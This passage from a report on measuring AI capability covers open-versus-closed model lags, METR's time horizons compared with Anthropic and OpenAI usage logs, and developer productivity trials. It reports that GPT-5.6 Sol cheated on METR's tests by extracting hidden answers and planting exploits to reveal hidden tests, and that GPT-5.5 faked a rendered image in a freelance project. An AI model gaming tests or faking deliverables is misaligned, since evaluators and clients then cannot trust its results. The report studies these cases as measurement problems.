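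Newer comparisons give similar lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on a cybersecurity version of the ECI in October 2026. Open models also trailed by about 7 months on Epoch's test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, a subject AI developers have practised much less.

The cyber results may slightly understate the capability of open models, as AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them. The comparison also gives every model the same number of tokens, regardless of price. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro. Someone with $85 could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro, although that helps only if its failures are partly due to chance. V4 Pro's price advantage is less consistent against GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed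 model of similar capability. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost anywhere from 53% less to 41% more, depending on the benchmark.

### Why held-out tests might exaggerate the gap

To keep held-out questions from developers, evaluators often run open models through third-party hosts that promise not to store data. The WeirdML team and METR do this, as does Epoch AI for FrontierMath. These hosts sometimes run a model with subtle faults that lower its scores. Such faults would affect open models mainly on held-out tests, which could make the models look as if they had been tuned to public tests. Hosting faults can't explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond.

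Some closed developers have also had more access to the held-out questions. OpenAI can see most of FrontierMath. When ARC Prize tests a closed model, the semi-private ARC questions pass through the developer's own servers, while questions for open models go through other companies. If either kind of access raised closed models' scores, those models crossed thresholds too early, which makes the measured lag too long. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI supply four of the 17-benchmark study's eight held-out tests, so this access could affect the study's results, but nobody has shown that it raised any scores.

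Unreleased models would instead make the true lag longer. Epoch points out that closed developers don't always release their best models, for reasons of safety or competition. If a company keeps a model to itself for three months, a lag counted from release dates misses those three months. But open developers also finish their models some time before releasing them, so the true lag is longer only by the difference between the two delays.

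### The lag in training compute

Epoch AI compared open and closed models by both benchmarks and training compute in a 2024 report. According to TIME, its lead researcher, Ben Cottier, put the overall lag at about a year. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a range of 5 to 22 months from the same report, depending on the task. Llama 3.1 405B matched the original GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out. It was also among the first open models to use more training compute than GPT-4, so in that case the lag was about the same by either measure.

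The two measures have since moved far apart. Epoch's estimates for two open models released shortly before V4 Pro, one of them DeepSeek's own, show how far:

| Model | Access | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
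| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 scores about as well as the best closed models of six months earlier. By training compute, it is at least 34 months behind, because GPT-4 had already used more than three times as much by March 2023. Estimates based on compute alone would put these open models below GPT-4, which is more than 20 points too low on the index.

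The companies' total resources differ widely too. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models closely, calls it surprising that such differences haven't produced a growing lead and describes the gap as steady at about six months. The 17-benchmark study instead found that the lag has grown since January 2025. But it also found that the lag was smallest then, just after DeepSeek R1 came out, so some growth since isn't surprising.

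### Tuning, distillation or efficiency

Tuning to public tests can't explain most of the difference between the lag in capability and the lag in compute. If tuning caused the whole four-month difference between held-out and public tests, Kimi K2.5 would be about ten months behind in capability but still 34 months behind in compute. Most of the remaining difference must come from better methods and data, which have also helped closed developers. GPT-5, for example, scores 24 points higher than GPT-4 with about three times the compute.

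It is harder to tell whether open developers get more from their compute than closed ones do. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-5 used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. At the average k from the Llama families, that should be worth 10 to 12 points, and half a year of better methods should have made up 3 or 4 of them. Kimi K2.5 should therefore be 6 to 8 points behind GPT-5, but the gap is less than 2. The compute-based estimate for Kimi K2.5 is about five points too low, which is roughly four months of frontier progress. That is close to the difference between the public and held-out lags, so on these figures, tuning alone could explain why Kimi K2.5 does better than its compute suggests.

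That agreement depends heavily on the reference model. Grok 4 used about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scores slightly lower. If Grok 4 replaces GPT-5 in the calculation, the compute-based estimate is 15 to 18 points too low, far more than tuning could plausibly explain. Either xAI used its compute inefficiently or Moonshot used its own very well. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because the compute figures for both closed models are labelled speculative.

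Distillation from closed models could also contribute. It would help explain why open developers stay several months behind despite much smaller budgets, because they can't learn from a model until they can use it. But published methods and staff who change employers would have a similar effect. Distillation doesn't by itself explain why open models do better on public tests, unless developers mostly collect answers to questions like those in the tests.

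The 17-benchmark study speculates that open models are even further behind closed ones in real work than on held-out tests, because large closed developers have more business customers, more feedback from real use and less need to impress people with benchmark scores.

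## Task length in METR's tests and in real use

Task length is a natural unit for comparing tests with real work, because METR expresses its time horizons in hours of human work and AI companies now estimate the same thing from their logs. The estimates from real use range from about 15 minutes to 19 hours, and much of that spread comes from differences in what people counted.

### How METR fits a time horizon

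METR introduced its time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The version it used for most of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

METR first needs to know how long each task takes a human. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as a two-hour task. The model attempts every task six times, and METR fits the S-shaped curve described earlier to the results, using the logarithm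 of the human times.

The curve gives a horizon for any success rate q:

horizon at q = h × ((1 − q) / q)^(1/b)

Here h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. For q = 80%, the fraction is 1/4. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours therefore has an 80% horizon of 75 minutes if b is 1, but only about 30 minutes if b is 0.6. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

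A model with a 50% success rate on a set of tasks may consistently succeed or fail on many of them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The people METR hires to do its tasks have never seen the project before, so they take longer than an employee who knows it well. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. If an experienced employee would need half as long, a two-hour horizon represents one hour of that employee's work. Many of the longest human times are estimates, because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

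The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one early GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration came from changing the test.

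Time horizons agree fairly well with other benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts their capability score C into a horizon in minutes, exp(3.69C − 4.58), with an R² of 0.85. It gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and about 180 for GPT-5, close to METR's values. But a bias common to most benchmarks would affect both measures, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The formula also magnifies small errors, since overestimating C by 0.1, about two months of progress at the frontier, raises the horizon by 45%.

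### Where the measurement fails

In January, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. METR corrected a fitting error in March, so its current values differ somewhat. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so there were too few failures on long tasks to show where its success rate falls to 50%.

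Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is "at least 16 hours". METR gives no upper limit and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem by cheating more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

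| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. That may give too low a value, since a model that cheats on a task might also be able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit in the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

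METR has since changed what it tests. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments. On 20 November, it published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents evidence on how far public models could speed up AI research.

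Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, says the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Adding longer coding tasks would extend the measurement's range but would not reveal this weakness.

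### Success and task length in Anthropic's logs

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) checked whether success also declines on longer tasks in real use. They sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and a million exchanges from its API, which businesses use to connect Claude to their own software. All were from one week in November 2025. Claude read the anonymised transcripts, estimated how long a person would need for each task and judged whether the task had succeeded. The researchers averaged the results by type of work, using a US catalogue of job tasks called O*NET, and fitted a straight line to the averages.

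In the API traffic, success fell from around 60% on tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more, and the trend line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success declined much more slowly, and the trend line would reach 50% at about 19 hours if extended that far. METR puts the 50% point for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two months earlier, at about 2 hours. The logs presumably include other Claude models too, so even the models being compared match only loosely.

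At face value, METR's test understates the task length at which success falls to half. That length is 1.75 times as long on the API and more than 9 times as long on Claude.ai. The smaller gap could be noise. METR's interval for Sonnet 4.5 runs from 59 to 252 minutes, which includes the API figure of 3.5 hours, and when METR ran the same tasks on different evaluation software, its estimate rose from 122 to 164 minutes.

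The larger gap is harder to dismiss, but the 19-hour estimate is sensitive to small errors in judging success. Tasks on Claude.ai averaged only 3.1 hours, with a success rate of 67%. A line from there to 50% at 19 hours falls by about one point an hour, so if Claude were five points too generous in judging success, the estimate would be about five hours lower. The API line falls by roughly three points an hour, and the same error would make it reach 50% at about 2 hours, which is METR's figure, instead of 3.5. After comparing Claude's judgements with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts, Appel and colleagues are confident only that their measures point in the right direction.

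The comparison also changes with the success rate, since METR's tests give a shorter task length than the API traffic at 50% success but a longer one at 80%. In the API traffic, Claude succeeded on only about 60% of tasks that took less than an hour, so the reported figures give no task length at which it averaged 80%. On METR's tasks, Sonnet 4.5 would have an 80% horizon of about half an hour if b is 1.

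This can happen because success depends much less on task length in the logs than in METR's tests. METR removes or repairs confusing tasks, so a capable model can solve nearly all the short ones. In real use, a short request can still fail because the prompt is vague or a file is missing. The way Anthropic records API use may also explain part of the low success rate. Each record contains one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer job, so Claude may mark a step as a failure even though the next exchange fixes it.

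### How long agents run before people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software on a user's computer. The paper measures the length of each turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that about one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It later fell to about 42 minutes.

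Anthropic contrasts the 42 minutes with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable. The Claude Code figure is the time the agent spends working, while METR's is the time a person would need. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, 42 minutes of its work corresponds to 3.5 hours of human work, and at ten times the speed it corresponds to seven hours, which is more than METR's estimate. A long turn may also end in failure, so its length doesn't show what the model can do.

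Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Other findings support this, but the difference between 42 minutes and five hours is not evidence for it. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping when new models came out, which suggests that users were learning to trust the tool or that the tool was improving. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still paying attention.

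Many stops have little to do with the limits of the model. Claude most often stopped by itself to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), and users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone. Growth in the user base can also shorten the typical turn without any change in the model. Anthropic gives this as one possible reason for the decline after mid-January, since the number of users doubled in about a month.

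### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) charts how often coding agents succeeded at tasks from the company's researchers between January and July 2026. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose over the period.

The writer Ramez Naam reads the chart as showing an 80% horizon of roughly 15 minutes. This is only a rough reading, because OpenAI doesn't state a horizon and the chart groups tasks into ranges of length. The text does support the view that agents were far from working reliably alone, since more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

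Naam's figure of 15 minutes shouldn't be compared with METR's headline figures, which are for 50% success. GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest 50% estimate, 11.3 hours, becomes an 80% horizon of about 2.8 hours if b is 1. That is still 11 times Naam's figure, but the 50% estimate is 45 times his figure.

An agent can also have a short 80% horizon and a long 50% horizon. If success in real research falls slowly with task length (for example, with b at 0.3), an 80% horizon of 15 minutes implies a 50% horizon of about 25 hours. So Naam's reading doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's claim that its agents can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents might do some of those tasks and still fail at one in five 15-minute tasks.

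It isn't clear whether OpenAI's data make agents look better or worse than they are. Human help raises the success rate, and OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. But researchers also gave agents harder work as the year went on, which would lower the rate.

### How users' choices change the apparent horizon

METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas users choose what to ask. People learn which tasks an assistant does badly and stop asking for them, particularly long tasks that take a lot of effort to set up. Appel and colleagues warn that success rates in the logs will therefore overstate what the model could do across all possible tasks.

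Suppose half of all tasks at every length are tidy, with clear instructions, and half are messy. The model does better on the tidy ones, and its ability stays fixed. Users bring equal numbers of tidy and messy one-hour tasks, but they are more selective with long tasks.

| Task length | Success on tidy tasks | Success on messy tasks | Success on all tasks | Tidy share of what users bring | Success in the logs |
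|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 60% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 hours | 70% | 30% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 10% | 30% | 100% | 50% |

The 50% horizon would be four hours in a test with randomly drawn tasks. It is 16 hours in the logs because the 16-hour tasks users bring are all tidy.

Users' selection of tasks can also hide progress. Suppose a new model succeeds 10 points more often on every kind of task. On random tasks, it would succeed 60% of the time at four hours and 40% at 16, so its horizon would double to about eight hours. But users might trust it more and let messy tasks make up a quarter of their 16-hour requests. The logged success rate at that length would then be 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, the same as before. Appel and colleagues likewise note that a better model might show no improvement on their chart.

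Users also differ in experience. Anthropic (2026) later found that people who had used Claude for longer attempted higher-value tasks and were still more likely to succeed. Some of that success comes from the users' own skill in knowing how to ask and when to object.

People can also divide a long job into steps and check each one. A model with a two-hour horizon and b = 1 would complete a 16-hour task by itself about 11% of the time. If a user splits the job into eight two-hour steps and allows up to five attempts at each, the chance of finishing is (1 − 0.5⁵)⁸, or about 78%. This assumes that the user recognises every failure and that each new attempt has a 50% chance of success. The second assumption is optimistic, because GPT-5 failed every time on a third of the tasks near its horizon. On those tasks, the user would have to contribute something new, such as a correction or a missing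 fact. Either way, the user does part of the work, and the logged success rate includes that help.

Other differences make real work harder than METR's tests. Workplace tasks often depend on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge of the project, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and its study of SWE-bench patches found a much shorter time horizon when maintainers judged the code than when automatic tests did. But a chat user may be less strict than either and accept a useful draft. Claude can only guess from the transcript whether the user got what they wanted, and it can't see a bug the user finds the next day.

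### Which comparisons are like for like

The figures differ in several ways at once:

| Data | What the time measures | Who judges success | Human help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Human working time, measured or estimated | Mostly automatic scoring | None | 50% at 2 hours |
| Claude API traffic | Claude's estimate of human time | Claude | Outside the single exchange | 50% at 3.5 hours |
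| Claude.ai chats | Claude's estimate of human time | Claude | Throughout the chat | 50% at about 19 hours (extrapolated) |
| Claude Code turns | The agent's running time | Nobody | Ends the turn | Median 45 seconds, 99.9th percentile about 42 minutes |
| OpenAI's research tasks | Estimated human time | An AI classifier | Often | 80% at roughly 15 minutes (Naam's reading) |

Two models' time horizons can be compared if METR ran both models on the same tasks with the same harness, both horizons are well below 16 hours, and neither model cheated much. GPT-5 at 214 minutes and Opus 4.5 at 320 meet these conditions, although their intervals overlap. Sonnet 4.5's 122 minutes comes from an older set of tasks, so the comparable figure for Opus 4.5 is the 289 minutes it scored on that set. The cybersecurity horizons from the UK's AISI come from a different set of tasks and change greatly with the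 token budget.

The API and Claude.ai figures share a grader and a definition of task length, so the difference between them probably reflects how people use the two services. But it combines the benefit of conversation with the effect of choosing different tasks. METR's 2 hours and the API's 3.5 hours are the most comparable figures from a test and real use, since both refer to human time and 50% success. They agree within METR's margin of error. The Claude Code turns can't be compared with these figures.

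Even if the methods matched perfectly, the comparison would apply only to coding-related work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to areas such as self-driving and general computer use, with less reliable data. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but from very different levels, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Coding-related work made up about a third of Claude.ai conversations and nearly half of API traffic in Anthropic's logs, so much of that use falls outside what METR's time horizon was built to measure.

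## Software developers: benchmark gains and measured output

Scores on coding tests such as SWE-bench Verified have risen quickly. If these gains carry over to ordinary work, programmers who use AI models should be finishing noticeably more software. Researchers have measured working time, the number of code changes and the software that reaches users, with results ranging from a slowdown to a doubling.

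### METR's trials with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, in large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They first listed the tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could choose whether to use it, and they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial compared the developers' working time on these tasks with their time on similar tasks without AI.

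Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning 38%. A survey of these developers would have shown a speedup instead of a slowdown, which is a good reason to distrust usage-based estimates that rely on how productive people feel.

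The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also knew their projects very well, which left the AI less to contribute. AI slowed them down more on tasks they were more familiar with. Becker and colleagues call the slowdown some evidence that capability in real use is lower than benchmarks suggest. But they had early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a fix in some of these same projects, while leaving out documentation, tests or required formatting. The models could apparently do much of what a coding benchmark checks, but developers still had to spend time on the rest of the job.

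This result applies to the tools of early 2025 and a small group of unusually experienced developers. In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with the same design, involving 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and by February 2026 it had data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks AI probably did speed these developers up by then, but calls its data an unreliable guide to the size of the effect.

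The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Among those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

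A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four. AI saves 38% of the time overall, but if the developer leaves those four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%. METR expects this problem to get worse as AI improves, so such trials will understate the savings from the best tools the most.

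Other problems have less obvious effects. Some developers ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long one task had taken. The new recruits also came from a wider mix of projects, including smaller and newer ones, where you'd expect AI to help more. Their estimated time saving was still smaller than the returning developers', but the intervals are so wide that the difference may be noise.

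### Doubling pull requests at one company

Company records can be studied without asking people to give up AI, but they make it harder to tell what AI caused. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines records for 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that it would double merged pull requests (PRs) per engineer within a year. Among the 564 developers active in at least three months, the average number of PRs written per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

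That figure compares two periods, so it includes everything else that changed at the company in between. For their main estimate, He and colleagues compared each developer's output with that developer's output before using AI and with colleagues' output in the same month. This gives a gain of 1.46 times. Only about 12% came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods put the average gain at roughly 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue, plausibly, that those methods understate an effect that grows over time, but the size of AI's contribution remains quite uncertain.

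Developers don't seem to have split the same work into smaller PRs to meet their managers' target, because the median PR grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But PRs that fixed bugs increased faster than PRs overall, and He and colleagues can't tell whether those PRs fixed old bugs or new ones in AI-written code.

The added code also needed review, but the company's total PRs grew 3.1 times while its number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of PRs that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI review bots covered 84% of PRs by the end. Developers merged 85% of PRs, down from 91%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, and the share of PRs that undid earlier changes didn't rise. These results are mildly reassuring about quality, but lenient reviewers merge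 more bad code, and developers don't undo changes because of bugs they haven't found.

By the end of the study, the company was labelling about 90% of its PRs as written by AI. If its developers had kept writing as many PRs themselves as before, the total would have had to grow tenfold to reach that share. The total per developer only doubled, so PRs without the label must have fallen from about 21 per developer a month to about four, which suggests that AI replaced most of the PRs people would otherwise have written themselves.

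Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, but it does not report that AI has produced a sustained doubling of its pace of development. The 80% figure doesn't show how much more code was written than engineers would have produced unaided. Total output could have risen fivefold if people wrote as much as before, or stayed the same if Claude replaced them line for line. The pace of development is more relevant to forecasting, but measuring AI's effect on it requires a comparison with what Anthropic would have achieved without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

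### From code to software that people use

PRs are still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and measured several stages of their work. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Drawing the comparison group from the previous year avoids filling it with people who use AI privately. Other changes over that year can affect the estimate, although the researchers got reassuring results when they applied the method to coding tools without AI.

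Their combined estimates for adopting all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone) are as follows.

| What they counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3× |

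AI raised the number of commits by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%, so its estimated effect on output depends on which is counted. Lines of code are the least informative of the three measures, since AI can write more code than a job needs.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, sharply on the App Store and the Chrome Web Store, with little change on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, hasn't risen on any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may be slow to find them, and the data aren't enough to tell which. Total use could also stay flat even if developers became more productive, because people have only so much time for apps. The marketplace data also exclude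 software that firms write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

### Freelance projects as a test

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) took another approach with the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on work that someone has already paid for. It covers many kinds of freelance work, including web apps, data analysis, architecture, 3D design and video. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects came from freelancers on Upwork, and the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

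The best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects when the test came out in October 2025. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Poor elicitation is unlikely to explain much of the remaining shortfall, because each model had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its work. The budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5.

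Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified, but the 80-point difference doesn't measure how much SWE-bench overstates capability, because much of the index consists of visual and audio work that requires the model to operate graphical software. The index also gives no credit for a nearly finished project that a person could fix in ten minutes. However, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

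Measured success rates depend heavily on the judge. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it so that its pass rate matched that of human evaluators on older models. On newer models it was far too generous, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a room, while its actual 3D model was crude, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file. Anthropic's and OpenAI's estimates of success in real use also relied on AI judges. Those judges assessed different work, but the Center's results are a reason to suspect that they were also too generous, and increasingly so with newer models.

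Results on the index also limit how far time horizons apply, because success doesn't fall as projects get longer. A model may finish coding in minutes that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a short piece of music.

### Overstated capability or slow adaptation?

One of two common readings of the gap between coding scores and output is that benchmarks overstate useful capability, because they leave out review, knowledge of the project and coordination with other people. *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (Becker, 2025) starts its explanation by noting that a coding benchmark rewards a patch that passes the tests, whereas METR's trial rewarded finishing a change sooner. METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of passing patches supports this reading. So does He and colleagues' finding that adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since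 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the whole cause.

The other reading is that output understates capability, because organisations adapt slowly and steps that AI hasn't sped up limit the result. Amdahl's law, originally a rule about computer hardware, shows how strong this limit can be. If coding takes a share p of working time and AI makes it s times faster, then

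speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding is 40% of a developer's work and becomes three times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/3), or about 1.36. In a 40-hour week, 16 hours of coding shrink to a little over 5, but the other 24 hours remain, for a total of just over 29. Even if coding were instant, the overall speedup would be only 1.67. A very large gain on a coding test could therefore be real and still produce only a modest gain in finished work.

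The law also applies to the company that doubled its PRs. Speeding up a task that takes less than half of working time cannot double total output. So either coding took more than half of the developers' time, or something else changed too. The company did automate much of its review.

Amdahl's law doesn't explain the slowdown in METR's first trial, because it can shrink a gain but can't turn it into a loss. A slowdown requires AI to add work, such as checking the code it writes. If checking adds four hours to the week in the example, the speed-up falls from 1.36 to 1.2, and if it adds about 11 hours, the gain disappears.

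Demirer and colleagues fit a more flexible model, in which extra code can partly make up for limited human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights gives

output = (½x⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

where x is the growth in the supply of code and human effort stays the same. Tripling the code raises output by 24%, and an unlimited supply raises it by 26%. Their full model links several such stages.

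This fits the pattern in the table, but the elasticity was estimated from that pattern, so the fit isn't separate evidence for human bottlenecks. Commits would also grow much faster than releases if AI tools mostly produced code that wasn't worth releasing. In the model, that would look like scarce human effort even though the real cause was poor code.

The two readings are also hard to separate because time spent on review can support either one. Reviewers may spend an hour on each patch because some patches contain subtle mistakes, which is a limit of the model, or because company rules require two signatures on everything, which is a limit of the organisation. The company that He and colleagues studied cut human review considerably with no visible rise in reversed changes. Much of the review may have been unnecessary, or the damage may take longer to appear.

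### Evidence that would separate the readings

A trial could randomly assign developers to an older or a newer model and record how long each stage takes them, including checking and revision. Nobody would have to work without AI, which should greatly reduce METR's selection problem. If the newer model scored much higher on benchmarks but developers using it took just as long to produce code that a maintainer would accept, that would favour the first reading. If they produced acceptable code much sooner but releases didn't increase, the bottleneck would be between acceptable code and release. METR is considering other designs, such as shorter, better-paid experiments, or having each developer use AI for every task or for none. The every-or-none design would stop developers holding back particular tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to take part.

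Another useful test would keep the model fixed and change the organisation, for example by giving randomly chosen teams more reviewers. A large rise in finished work would mean that earlier output had understated what the model could contribute. Existing records can't easily show this because companies adopt new models while their staff are still learning to use the old ones. He and colleagues tested for a jump in output after each major model release, but they found an equally large jump after a made-up release date in August 2025, so they couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of growing use. Demirer and colleagues report that the effects they found track major model launches, which points towards capability, although a launch also brings publicity and may lead people to use the tools more.

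Developers who work alone offer an easier way to test whether slow organisations explain the small rise in output, because they don't have to wait for colleagues or redesign company processes. If their releases have risen as little as everyone else's, slow organisations can't be the main explanation. Lone developers still have to test the code and decide what is worth building, which could also limit their output.

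Any of these comparisons would need to follow the code for a year or more. Counting merges and reversals within a few weeks leaves out most of the extra work caused by software that is hard to maintain, and a company that produces twice as many changes now may spend next year repairing them.
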